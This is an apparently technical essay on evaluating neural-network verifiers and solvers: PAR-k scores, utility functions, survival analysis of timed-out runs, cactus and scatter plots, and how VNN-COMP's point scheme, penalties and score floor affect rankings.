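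The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of the n running times. Any fivefold increase in one running time affects it equally, whether from 1 second to 5 or from 20 seconds to 100. With timeouts counted as 100 seconds, A's geometric mean is 4.7 seconds and B's is 10.3, which reverses the order of the ordinary means. Counting A's timeouts as 1,000 seconds raises its geometric mean only to 7.5. B would have the lower geometric mean only if the penalty were more than 48 times the cutoff.

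A geometric mean therefore gives a lot of weight to speed on easy instances and little to failures. It is also sensitive to start-up time, which can double a run of one second but hardly affects a run of 80. Researchers who compare optimisation programs often add a constant to every time before taking the mean, then subtract it from the result. With a constant of 10 seconds, the results are 9.2 seconds for A and 12.5 for B, so the gap narrows but A still has the lower mean.

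Developers often prefer to report a speed-up, such as "three times as fast". On the eight instances that A and B both solved, this can mean several things:

| Way of calculating A's speed-up over B | Result |
|---|---|
| B's total time divided by A's | 2.6 |
| geometric mean of the eight ratios | 2.9 |
| ordinary mean of the eight ratios | 3.1 |

The ratio of total times depends mostly on the slow instances, while the arithmetic and geometric means of the per-instance ratios give each instance equal weight. The arithmetic mean can make each tool appear slower than the other. Suppose one tool takes twice as long as another on one instance and half as long on a second. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25 whichever tool's time is the divisor. The geometric mean is 1, as it should be.

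All three speed-ups leave out instances 9 and 10, where B was faster. On instance 9, B took 60 seconds and A more than 100, so B was at least 1.67 times as fast. Recording the cutoff as A's time would make this lower bound look like an exact speed-up. It would also make the speed-up depend on the cutoff: if A still timed out at 1,000 seconds, B would appear 16.7 times as fast with the same 60-second run. A speed-up should therefore be reported with the number of instances it covers and, for each tool, the number that only that tool solved.

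### What PAR-k assumes about the value of an answer

PAR-k combines speed and success in one number, but the penalty is a choice. Write κ for the cutoff and tᵢ for the time on instance i, with tᵢ infinite if the tool never answers. For n instances,

$$\text{PAR-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(t_i,\kappa) \;+\; (k-1)\,\kappa\cdot\frac{\text{number unsolved}}{n}$$

For A at a cutoff of 100 seconds, PAR-2 is 22 + 100 × 0.2 = 42. PAR-k ranks tools as if each answer were worth (k − 1)κ seconds of computing time.

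When k is 1, this value is zero, which is why Graham and colleagues object to the cutoff-counted mean. Suppose a user pays for each second of computing and earns a fixed sum for each answer. Ranking tools by the cutoff-counted mean is equivalent to setting that sum to zero, and then the user would have no reason to run a verifier. This is also why A could lead at a cutoff of 85 seconds with two fewer answers.

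With a larger k, the value of an answer depends on the cutoff. Under PAR-2, an answer is worth 50 seconds of computing when the cutoff is 50 seconds and four hours when the cutoff is four hours, although the user's needs haven't changed. Raising the cutoff can also improve the score when no run gets faster. B's PAR-2 falls from 25.2 to 19.2 when the cutoff rises from 50 to 100 seconds, because two runs are no longer penalised. PAR scores with different cutoffs are therefore not comparable. An evaluator who knows roughly what an answer is worth can replace (k − 1)κ in the formula with that figure.

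Graham and colleagues quote a question that the organisers of the SAT Competition, a contest for satisfiability solvers, asked in 2009. One solver takes 1,000 seconds in total to solve 100 instances and another takes 100 seconds to solve the same ones, but the slower solver also solves one more. Which is better? The organisers thought the answer depended on the user. In recent years the competition has used PAR-2 with a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, which favours the slower solver because solving the extra instance lowers its total by at least 5,000 seconds, far more than the 900 seconds it loses on the others.

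*Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu et al., 2020) is an early example of the use of PAR-2 in neural network verification. It introduced GDVB, a method that generates benchmarks by varying features of a network and a property, such as the number of layers or the size of the input set. Xu et al. compared nine verifiers with a four-hour cutoff and counted every result other than "sat" or "unsat" as eight hours, so an incomplete verifier could not improve its score by returning "unknown" early.

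The table below shows the two best tools' averages on the 30 problems derived from a digit classifier, taken over five trained versions of each network. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Verifier | Solved | PAR-2 | Part due to penalties | Mean over solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 22.0 | 8,636 s | 7,680 s | about 1,300 s |
| ERAN, DeepPoly version | 21.0 | 9,206 s | 8,640 s | about 810 s |

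Penalties make up 89 per cent of Neurify's score and 94 per cent of ERAN's. ERAN was faster on the problems it solved, but Neurify scored better because it solved one more. Ranking the nine tools by PAR-2 gave the same order as ranking them by the number of instances solved, both here and on a second benchmark based on a steering network. With a long cutoff and many failures, PAR-2 adds little to a count of solved instances except when two tools solve almost the same number.

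### Deadlines in place of penalties

An evaluator can state preferences more explicitly with a utility function, which assigns each running time a value, usually between 0 and 1. A tool's score is its average value over all instances. Graham and colleagues start from six assumptions about rational preferences between algorithms, such as preferring a faster answer to a slower one. They prove that anyone who accepts all six must rank algorithms by the average of some utility function.

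The number of solved instances is one example. Its utility function is 1 for any time below the cutoff and 0 afterwards, so an answer after one second counts as much as one just before the cutoff. This suits a user with a fixed deadline who gains nothing by finishing early.

Many users don't know their deadline exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 seconds, and an answer is useful only if it arrives in time. The value of a run that takes t seconds is then the probability that the deadline comes later, 1 − t/100. The average probability of meeting the deadline is 0.78 for A and 0.808 for B. These equal 1 − 22/100 and 1 − 19.2/100, where 22 and 19.2 are the cutoff-counted means, so both measures rank the tools in the same order. The cutoff-counted mean is therefore a sensible way to compare tools when the deadline is uncertain in this way, although it looks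 absurd as a measure of profit.

If users know only the average deadline, Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution that assumes the least beyond that average. With an average deadline of m seconds, the value of a run that takes t seconds is then

$$u(t) = e^{-t/m}$$

A's two timed-out runs could still meet a deadline later than 100 seconds, so its score may be a range:

| Average deadline | Score of A | Score of B |
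|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.627 | 0.421 |
| 100 s | 0.780 to 0.854 | 0.850 |
| 1,000 s | 0.798 to 0.979 | 0.981 |

If the average deadline is 10 seconds, A is clearly better, and its timeouts hardly matter because an answer after 100 seconds is almost worthless. If the average deadline is 1,000 seconds, B is better, even if A would have finished just after the cutoff. If the average deadline is 100 seconds, the runs don't show which is better, and the evaluator needs a longer cutoff.

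Censored runs are thus much less of a problem for a utility function than for a true average, because the unseen times can change the score only by a limited amount. Graham and colleagues calculate that 666 randomly drawn instances are enough to estimate a tool's score to within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, if runs are cut off when the value has dropped to 0.05. For an average deadline of 100 seconds, this cutoff is 300 seconds. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer runs will often be enough, but ten are too few to infer much about other instances.

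Graham and colleagues rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several utility functions, and each one produced a different top three. They also picked the best of 972 settings of the solver minisat for each of four functions. A setting picked for one function sometimes achieved only 63 per cent of the best possible score under another.

An evaluator who is unsure which function to use can check how much the ranking depends on it. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this for the 2023 SAT Competition in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*. With a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, the winner stayed in first place whatever penalty they chose. Under PAR-2, it lost first place when they lowered the cutoff below about 1,000 seconds, and the solver ranked fourth was best for most shorter cutoffs. In the invented example, too, B leads at a cutoff of 100 seconds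 and A at 50, whatever the penalty.

Some tools can be compared without a utility function. If one tool has solved at least as many instances as another at every time limit, and more at some limit, it can't score lower under any utility function that gives faster answers higher scores. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. It held between the 2023 winner and only two of the other solvers. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A solved more instances at every limit below 8 seconds and B solved more at every limit of 60 seconds or longer.

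### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers face censoring whenever a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also works for programs. *Too much information* (2022), a study of satisfiability solvers, uses it for solver runs that ended early. The estimate gives the share of runs that would still be unfinished after t seconds:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

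Each tᵢ is a time at which at least one run finished, dᵢ is the number of runs that finished at that time, and nᵢ is the number still running just before it.

For A, two of the ten runs in progress finish at 1 second, so the estimate drops to 8/10. At 2 seconds, two of the remaining eight finish, and it drops to 8/10 × 6/8 = 0.6. It reaches 0.4 at 3 seconds and 0.2 at 4, then stays there until the cutoff. The estimated share of solved instances is 0.8, the same as a direct count gives.

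The area under this curve up to a chosen time is the restricted mean, the average time until a run either finishes or reaches that limit. For A, up to 100 seconds, it is

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 \times 96 = 22$$

This is the mean running time with each timeout counted at the cutoff. When every run has the same cutoff and only timeouts are censored, survival analysis adds nothing beyond the share of runs solved and this mean.

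It becomes useful when runs have different cutoffs. Suppose an evaluator runs B on ten instances with the usual limit of 100 seconds, but a fault in the script shortens the limit to 6.5 seconds for five of them. The five runs with the full limit take 5, 6, 7, 8 and 80 seconds. Of the five with the shorter limit, two finish, after 5 and 6 seconds, and the script stops the other three.

| Time | Running just before | Finished | Factor | Estimated share unfinished |
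|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.8 |
| 6 s | 8 | 2 | 6/8 | 0.6 |
| 7 s | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| 8 s | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| 80 s | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The complete data show that B solves 80 per cent of the instances within 8 seconds, and the estimate is also 80 per cent. Counting the three stopped runs as failures would give 60 per cent, and dropping them would give 86 per cent. The exact match is luck, but the method is sound. It takes into account that the three runs lasted at least 6.5 seconds, and assumes that they would have continued like the runs that were still going. The estimated restricted mean up to 100 seconds is 21.2 seconds, compared with a true value of 19.2 seconds. Entering 6.5 seconds for each stopped run would give 13.7 seconds.

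Censored times also matter when predicting how long a tool will take on a new instance. *SATzilla* (2011) describes a system that predicts several solvers' running times for a formula in order to choose between them. Its developers compared dropping censored runs, entering the cutoff as the running time, and using the cutoff as a lower bound, and they preferred the last. Their method fits a model, predicts the missing times, and then refits the model with these predictions included. *Run2Survive* (2020) applies survival analysis to the same task and predicts a distribution of running times, so that a user can weigh the risk of a timeout. The same methods would work for verifiers, but a prediction far beyond the longest cutoff depends on the model, since no run lasted that long.

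### When survival analysis gives the wrong answer

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how long the run would have taken. Suppose the script stops B after 6.5 seconds on its five slowest instances, instead of on a mixture. The other five runs finish after 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. The estimated share unfinished drops to zero at 7 seconds, when the only remaining run finishes. The estimate therefore implies that B solves every instance within 7 seconds, although it actually solves 60 per cent by then. The restricted mean is 6.4 seconds instead of 19.2.

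A verifier that stops when it predicts failure produces data of this kind, because it cuts off the runs that would have taken longest. Setting time limits by difficulty causes a similar error. In the Relusplitter benchmark, for example, the rewritten instances have longer limits than the originals. If an evaluator pools the two groups, only rewritten instances are still running after the shorter limits have passed, so the estimate treats the unfinished originals as if they were as hard as those rewritten instances. Estimating each group separately avoids the problem if every instance in a group has the same limit.

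Treating an early "unknown" as a censored run causes a different error. Censoring C's four "unknown" results at 0.1 seconds assumes that they might still have turned into answers. The other six runs all finish by 6 seconds, so the estimate implies that C solves every instance, when it actually solves 60 per cent and would never solve the rest.

A run that has ended with "unknown" can no longer end with an answer. Statisticians call such an ending a competing outcome, meaning an event that rules out the event of interest. The right summary is the cumulative incidence, the share of all runs that have ended in a particular way by time t. To calculate it for answers, the evaluator estimates the share of runs still going just before each finishing time, counting runs that ended in any way as finished. The evaluator then multiplies that share by the fraction of those runs that produced an answer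 at that time, and adds up the results. For C, 60 per cent of the runs are still going after 0.1 seconds. A third of them finish with an answer at 2 seconds, which adds 0.6 × 2/6 = 0.2 to the solved share. The finishes at 4 and 6 seconds add 0.2 each, bringing the solved share to 0.6.

Running out of memory and crashing on an unsupported operation are competing outcomes too. A power cut, however, stops runs regardless of their difficulty, so the evaluator can treat those runs as censored at that moment or, better, rerun them.

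## Plotting solved instances against time

A PAR-2 score compares tools at one cutoff and with one penalty. A cactus plot is a curve of how many instances a tool solves within each time limit up to the cutoff, so readers can choose the limit that suits them. The evaluator can draw it from the log alone.

### Building the curve

The evaluator takes the times of all the instances a tool solved, sorts them from shortest to longest, and raises the curve by one step at each time. Its height at t seconds is

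$$N(t) = \text{number of solved instances } i \text{ with } t_i \le t$$

Undecided runs add no step, whether they ended in a timeout, a crash or an early "unknown".

*PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) introduced a verifier of that name and listed its running times alongside those of four other tools. The table gives the times in seconds for ten of the paper's instances, run with a limit of 600 seconds. Each instance tests whether a small digit classifier keeps its label when each pixel may change by up to 0.05.

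| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | 3.99 | 2.76 | 4.10 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.64 | 2.98 | 3.73 | 2.97 | 2.80 |
| Neurify | 0.16 | 0.11 | timeout | timeout | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| nnenum | 0.06 | 78.65 | timeout | timeout | 1.13 | 462.01 | 127.57 | 61.14 | 2.77 | 33.17 |

Sorting each row gives the heights of the three curves:

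| Solved within | 0.2 s | 3 s | 10 s | 100 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neurify | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| nnenum | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Neurify leads until just before 4 seconds, when PEREGRiNN solves its ninth instance. The curves for the invented tools A and B also cross. When curves cross, the better tool depends on the time limit. If one tool dominates another, its curve is never below the other's.

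The plot doesn't show which instances a tool solved. Neurify and nnenum both reach eight, and the first table shows that they failed on the same two images. But nnenum's curve would look the same if its eight times belonged to a different set of images. From the heights of the curves, we can only conclude that two tools that solve a and b of n instances have at least a + b − n in common (or zero, if this is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For two tools that each solve eight of ten, the overlap is between six and eight.

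### Logarithmic and exchanged axes

On a linear time axis that ends at 600 seconds, all of PEREGRiNN's and Neurify's times in the example fall within the first 0.7 per cent of the width. Evaluators therefore often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios of time. If the axis runs from 0.01 to 600 seconds, the same times fall between 19 and 55 per cent of the way along it.

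A logarithmic axis also makes small differences in time look large. Between 0.16 and 2.76 seconds, Neurify has solved eight instances and PEREGRiNN none, and this 2.6-second gap takes up about a quarter of the axis. Only on a linear axis is the area above a curve proportional to the mean runtime with unsolved runs counted at the cutoff.

Timing errors also matter more on a logarithmic axis. In 2021, the incorrect start-up correction for GPU runs inflated ERAN's times by a few seconds, according to the notes to VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*. A three-second error that turns a 1-second run into a 4-second run moves it as far along the axis as a change from 100 to 400 seconds. Subtracting the start-up time can also leave a result of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so the evaluator has to set a smallest time and state it in the caption.

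Many researchers swap the axes, putting the number of solved instances on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. Khedr and colleagues do this, so their curves show the time limit each tool needs to solve a given number of instances. In this version, a better curve is lower and extends further to the right. Because both versions are called "cactus plots", a reader who doesn't check the axes may mistake the slowest tool for the best.

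### A comparison in which the curves crossed

The full comparison by Khedr and colleagues covers 300 instances. They combined 50 images of handwritten digits with three networks, which have 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLU nodes, and with two limits on the change to each pixel, 0.02 and 0.05. Every run had one processor core and 30 GB of memory. The appendix lists runs of up to 600 seconds, but the main results use a limit of 300 seconds:

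| Tool | Proven within 300 s, of 300 |
|---|---|
| PEREGRiNN | 206 |
| nnenum | 172 |
| Venus | 159 |
| Neurify | 149 |
| Marabou | 125 |

At very short time limits, Neurify proved far more instances than any other tool, but it never proved more than 150. Up to about 150 instances, nnenum was slower than Neurify but faster than PEREGRiNN and Venus, which were about equally fast. Beyond that, PEREGRiNN was the fastest. Neurify would have come first in a table of totals with a very short cutoff, but it came fourth of five at 300 seconds.

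Khedr and colleagues conclude that PEREGRiNN is slower than several tools on its best instances but more consistent across instances. The times for the ten images fit this description: PEREGRiNN took between 2.76 and 4.10 seconds, and nnenum took between 0.06 and 462 seconds. They also report that PEREGRiNN is on average 1.4 times as fast as Neurify, which gives a very different impression from the plot. On the eight images that Neurify solved, it was roughly 25 to 47 times as fast as PEREGRiNN. PEREGRiNN is presumably faster on average because the average includes Neurify's timeouts.

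The curves also cross in another of their experiments. PEREGRiNN replaces each ReLU with looser linear constraints and adds a penalty that steers the solver towards values the real network could produce. Khedr and colleagues compared it with one variant that weights the penalty equally across layers and another that has no penalty. The full version solved more instances than either, but only at time limits above about 1.2 seconds, so a test with a one-second limit would have shown no advantage for the weighted penalty. The experiment left out the two larger networks at the 0.05 setting, which removed 100 of the 300 instances, so its curves are not comparable with those in the main plot.

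### Scatter plots for pairs of tools

Unlike a cactus plot, a scatter plot pairs two tools' times on the same instance. Each instance is a dot, with one tool's time on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. A dot on the diagonal means both tools took the same time. Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a line parallel to the diagonal marks a fixed ratio, such as one tool being ten times as fast.

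In a scatter plot with PEREGRiNN's times on the horizontal axis and nnenum's on the vertical axis, images 1, 5 and 9 lie below the diagonal because nnenum was faster on them. Images 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10 lie above it. The cactus plot does not show that nnenum was faster on three images, because nnenum's curve is below PEREGRiNN's from 3 seconds onwards.

Images 3 and 4 have no finishing time for nnenum. The evaluator should place such dots on a separate line beyond the cutoff, for example at 1,200 seconds, and label the line "timeout". At 600 seconds, readers could confuse them with slow successes. On one instance with the largest network, PEREGRiNN finished after 534 seconds and nnenum after 588, and 588 is almost indistinguishable from 600 on a logarithmic axis. Instances on which both tools timed out share one spot in the corner, so the evaluator should print how many there are next to it.

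The timeout lines also show whether two tools solve different instances. König and colleagues give an example from VNN-COMP 2022. Both nnenum and PeregriNN were competitive on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. In a scatter plot, these instances would form a row of dots on each tool's timeout line.

This is especially useful when one tool runs on an ordinary processor and the other on a graphics processor. If the graphics processor sped up every run by the same factor, all the dots would move the same distance on logarithmic axes, but the speedup could not create an instance that only the slower tool solves. Dots on the timeout line of the graphics-processor tool therefore point to a difference in method, or to a limit such as graphics memory. König and colleagues compared both kinds of tool and found that the best verifiers complement each other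 and none is best on every instance.

Scatter plots are impractical for comparing many tools. Each plot compares two, so covering every pair of the 13 entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 would take 78 plots. An evaluator can print plots for the few pairs that matter for the conclusions, such as a new tool against the strongest existing one, and publish the times for the rest.

### Errors that distort a cactus plot

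| Error | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| wrong answers counted as solved | the curve is too high | it ends above the tool's number of accepted answers |
| benchmarks with different limits in one curve | the curve is too low at longer limits | many curves flatten at the same time |
| unsupported instances dropped for one tool only | its percentage is too high | the vertical axis shows percentages, and the totals differ or are missing |
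| safe and unsafe answers in one curve | strength on one kind hides weakness on the other | the caption gives only one total per tool |

Plotting wrong answers as solved instances can change which verifier appears to lead. On cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues credit SobolBox with 19 of the 21 instances and list its other two answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. A plot of all answers would show SobolBox solving all 21, ahead of α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, which each solved 20.

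When tools give contradictory answers, the evaluator's rule for handling the conflict also affects the curves, so the caption should state it. The scoring script for the 2021 competition has three options: a majority vote, rejecting an answer only if a single tool disagrees with the rest, or ignoring all conflicts.

When a plot pools benchmarks with different time limits, a given time on the horizontal axis doesn't mean that every instance was allowed to run that long. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, safeNLP supplies almost a third of the 3,373 instances and has a 20-second limit, while the 18 VGGNet16 instances have an average limit of 1,200 seconds. The pooled curve at 100 seconds therefore doesn't show how many instances a tool would solve with 100 seconds for each, because the safeNLP runs were stopped at 20 seconds.

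Plotting each benchmark separately, as Ladner and colleagues do, avoids this problem if all the instances in a benchmark have the same limit. For a single plot, an evaluator can divide each time by the limit for that instance. A 10-second run on safeNLP, where the limit is 20 seconds, and a 600-second run with a limit of 1,200 seconds would then both appear at 50 per cent.

The competition's pooled plots also show why a caption needs the number of instances. One is labelled "All Instances" and the other "All Scored Instances". The organisers state that every benchmark received at least one vote and that none was unscored, so the two plots should be identical if "all" means every instance in the competition. The second label may be left over from years with unscored benchmarks, or one plot may cover only the regular track (3,373 instances) and the other both tracks (3,618). Readers could tell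 which if each caption gave the number of instances.

Dropping unsupported instances can reverse a ranking. Bright solved 2,048 of the 2,408 instances in the benchmarks its team entered, or 85 per cent. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 of all 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 78 per cent. If the evaluator divides each count by the number of instances the team entered, Bright's curve ends higher than NeuralSAT's, although Bright solved 589 fewer instances. If the evaluator divides both counts by 3,373, Bright's share is 61 per cent. The 85 per cent is comparable only with NeuralSAT's result on the same 2,408 instances.

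A raw count avoids the change in denominator, but it doesn't show why an instance is missing. For one ACAS Xu property, the 2021 VNN-COMP results give finishing times for five tools, timeouts for six and a dash for two. A cactus plot doesn't distinguish the timeouts from the dashes.

Separate curves for safe and unsafe answers can also change the order of the tools. In 2026, NeuralSAT solved 960 more instances than n2v in total, but n2v found more counterexamples, 1,045 against 998. A user who mainly wants to find faults would miss this in a combined plot. SV-COMP's quantile plots use scores instead of counts, so they can reflect that some answers are worth more than others, but they also combine both kinds of answer in one curve.

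Khedr and colleagues also combine the two kinds. In their appendix, "sat" seems to mean that the property is satisfied, whereas in VNN-COMP it means that a counterexample exists. For image 37 on the smallest network, PEREGRiNN and nnenum both returned "sat" when each pixel could change by up to 0.02 and "unsat" when it could change by up to 0.05. Under the VNN-COMP meaning, these results would contradict each other, because any counterexample within 0.02 is also within 0.05.

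Neurify's fastest answers, at about 0.01 seconds, are "sat". That label usually means the verifier found a counterexample, but here it seems to mean the verifier proved the property, so Neurify's early lead probably comes from proofs. On this reading, the ten images in the example, which are all "unsat", would be unsafe. Khedr and colleagues ran nnenum with its adversarial search switched off, which may be why it took 462 seconds on image 6 while Neurify took 0.14.

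## Scoring solved, undecided and wrong answers

If a cactus plot leaves out wrong answers, they don't raise a tool's curve, but they also count no worse than timeouts. A false "safe" can do much more harm than no answer, because someone may rely on it. Competitions therefore deduct points for wrong answers. With a larger deduction, an answer must be more likely to be correct to be worth the risk.

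### The confidence a tool needs

VNN-COMP 2026 used the following points, as Ladner and colleagues report:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| correct "safe" | 10 |
| correct "unsafe", with a valid counterexample | 10 |
| unknown, timeout or runtime error | 0 |
| incorrect result | −150 |

Suppose a tool's answer is correct with probability p. If the tool prints it, the expected number of points is

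$$10p - 150(1-p)$$

If the tool prints "unknown" instead, it gets nothing. Answering therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{150}{160} = 0.9375$$

so the tool has to be more than 93.75 per cent sure. With g points for a right answer and a deduction of l for a wrong one, the threshold is l/(g + l). In earlier editions the deduction was 100 points, which gives 100/110, or 90.9 per cent.

A sound tool that answers only when it has finished a proof is above any threshold, unless it has a bug. The threshold matters for tools that give answers they haven't proved, such as SobolBox. On cGAN, the benchmark of image generators, SobolBox got 19 answers right in 2026 and received two penalties, a success rate of 90.5 per cent. Its total was 190 − 300 = −110 points. Under the old deduction, the total would still have been negative, at −10, because 90.5 per cent is also just below the old threshold.

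On safeNLP in 2025, SobolBox's unproved answers scored a net 4,800 points when counterexamples were checked under the zero-tolerance rule, but −56,320 when they were checked with the tolerance.

A conformal method, like the one in NNV and n2v, gives a probability that applies to a single random input rather than the whole input set, so this probability is not comparable to the threshold.

The deduction of 150 points makes one wrong answer as bad as 15 missing ones. This may suit a competition, where developers want to test new code and no safety decisions depend on the results. An engineer who would give up 1,000 correct answers to avoid one false "safe" needs a threshold of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. An evaluator serving such users should choose a larger deduction, or publish the counts of right and wrong answers so that readers can apply their own deduction.

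### Changes since 2020

VNN-COMP had no ranking in its first year, 2020, when teams ran their own tools on their own machines. The organisers introduced points in 2021 and have since dropped several parts of that scheme.

The fastest tool on each instance earned a bonus of two points, and the second fastest earned one. In an example from VNN-COMP's notes on the 2021 results, nnenum proved an ACAS Xu property in 7.37 seconds. After the organisers subtracted one second for start-up, nnenum was the fastest and got 12 points. Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and got 11, and the other tools that solved it got 10. Finishing first on five instances therefore earned as many extra points as solving one more. The bonus also lowered the confidence a tool needed to risk the 100-point penalty for a wrong answer. If it expected to be fastest, it stood to gain 12 points instead of 10, so the threshold fell to 100/112,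 or 89.3 per cent.

The organisers had dropped the time bonus by 2025, but the later reports do not make the exact year clear. Kaulen and colleagues state that the 2025 edition had no time bonus "as opposed to previous years", which suggests that 2025 was the first year without one. However, the organisers reuse the text of their rules, so this remark may be older than the report it appears in. For example, the 2026 report still describes the penalty as "increased compared to 2022", although that change dates from 2023.

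The 2021 rules also gave fewer points for an "unsafe" answer if simple tests could find a violation. This was reasonable, since such an instance reveals little about a verifier, but it made the line between easy and hard depend on which tests the organisers ran. The organisers now give ten points for every correct answer, including the many counterexamples that SuperSimple's plain attack can find.

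The change that most affected wrong answers was in how the organisers settled disagreements between tools. In 2021 they used a majority vote, because nobody knew the right answers in advance. Suppose four tools answer "safe" because their methods share a flaw, and a fifth finds a real counterexample. Under a majority vote, the fifth tool would lose 100 points despite being the only one that was right. Later editions required counterexamples, and a single valid one now decides the result, however many tools answer "safe".

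Increasing the deduction for a wrong answer from 100 to 150 points affected only tools that gave wrong answers, and it mattered most for those with many penalties. On safeNLP in 2026, nnenum solved 841 properties and had 54 penalties, which left it with 310 points. It would have had 3,010 under the old deduction.

### Scores relative to the best tool

The organisers don't add up these points directly, because safeNLP alone would then dominate the result. They convert each tool's points on a benchmark into a score:

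$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{the tool's points}}{\text{the best tool's points on that benchmark}}$$

The best tool gets 100 on every benchmark, and the final result is the sum over all benchmarks. The conversion changes the cost of a mistake, since the same 150 points are a larger share of a small total:

| Benchmark (2026) | Instances | Best tool's points | Cost of one penalty, in score |
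|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 1.4 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 1,860 | 8.1 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 | 1,000 | 15.0 |
| Cersyve | 12 | 120 | up to 100 |

The Cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for control systems. A tool that solved 11 of the 12 instances and got the last one wrong would score 110 − 150 = −40 points and lose the benchmark. On safeNLP, the same mistake would hardly affect the score.

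A penalty for the best tool also raises the other tools' scores. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances and received a penalty on the last, which reduced its total from 590 points to 440. Vibecheck solved 53 with no penalties, for a total of 530 points. Vibecheck therefore scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 83.0. If α,β-CROWN had printed "unknown" on that one instance, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. α,β-CROWN's lead in the overall ranking would have been 92.6 points instead of 65.4.

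An unconfirmed answer can affect other tools in the same way. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for "safe" answers on all 200 instances. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 and scored 61.5. No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so they may all be correct, but no tool found one to Marabou's unsound answers in 2023 either. Without ACT's results, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100 on this benchmark, Vibecheck 90.2 and PyRAT 56.9.

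An evaluator can avoid this dependence by dividing a tool's points by the maximum available, which is ten per instance. The tool's score then stays the same whoever else takes part. But a benchmark on which every tool scores poorly contributes little to the final ranking.

### When a negative total becomes zero

In the 2026 tables, a tool with a negative total on a benchmark gets a score of 0. The written rules don't mention this floor. Without it, SobolBox's −110 points on cGAN would give it a score of −55 instead of 0.

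The floor keeps a single bug from ruining a tool's overall score. Agate wrote invalid counterexample files, received 661 penalties on the safeNLP benchmark, and ended with −97,530 points there. Without the floor, its score on that benchmark would be −903, and winning nine other benchmarks would not make up the loss. Few developers would enter an early version of a tool if one faulty file-writing routine could lower its score this much.

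But once a tool's total on a benchmark is below zero, further wrong answers there cost nothing. A tool that can't solve anything on a benchmark also has nothing to lose by guessing. In the extreme case, a program could print "unsat" for every instance without opening the network file. On ACAS Xu it would be right on 139 properties and wrong on 47, which gives −5,660 points and a score of 0. It would do much better on five benchmarks where the tools found at most one counterexample:

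| Benchmark | Instances | Counterexamples found | Score for always printing "unsat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 1 | 73.3 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 0 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 0 | 100 |
| vision transformers | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| YOLO | 72 | 0 | 100 |

These scores add up to 473.3, more than SobolBox's 450.8 for the whole regular track. The organisers would be unlikely to accept such an entry, but an unsound tool can collect points in the same way by accident. Including enough unsafe instances in every benchmark would prevent this. A tool that always prints "unsat" loses points only if more than one instance in 16 is unsafe and some tool finds the counterexamples.

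The floor also affected the order of the tools in 2026. The last column below is recalculated from the published points and keeps the negative scores:

| Tool | Benchmarks with a negative total | Published score | Score without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | safeNLP, SoundnessBench | 1,725.5 | 1,520 |
| SuperSimple | SAT ReLU | 665.3 | 520 |
| ACT | distribution shifts | 650.3 | 595 |
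| nnenum | Cersyve | 489.3 | 389 |
| SobolBox | cGAN | 450.8 | 396 |

ACT would overtake SuperSimple, and SobolBox would overtake nnenum. NeuralSAT would stay in fourth place. A compromise would be to set a minimum score of −100 on each benchmark, so that a very bad result on one benchmark could cancel at most one perfect result.

### NeuralSAT's penalties on safeNLP

NeuralSAT shows how much a tool can lose by answering when it should have printed "unknown". On safeNLP in 2026, it proved 390 properties and refuted 573, so it solved 963 of the 1,080 instances. Only α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved more. But it also had 86 penalties, and its total was

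$$963 \times 10 - 86 \times 150 = 9{,}630 - 12{,}900 = -3{,}270$$

The organisers entered this as a score of 0. SobolBox, which found 203 counterexamples and answered nothing else, scored 18.8.

With "unknown" in those 86 places, NeuralSAT would have kept its 9,630 points and scored 89.2. It had eight more penalties on SoundnessBench, where it also scored 0 and would otherwise have scored 50.9. These were all its penalties in the regular track. Replacing all 94 with "unknown" gives the following totals, which are a recalculation and not the organisers' figures:

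| NeuralSAT's results | Total score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| as published | 1,725.5 | 4 |
| "unknown" for the 86 penalised answers on safeNLP | 1,814.7 | 3 |
| "unknown" for all 94 penalised answers | 1,865.6 | 3 |

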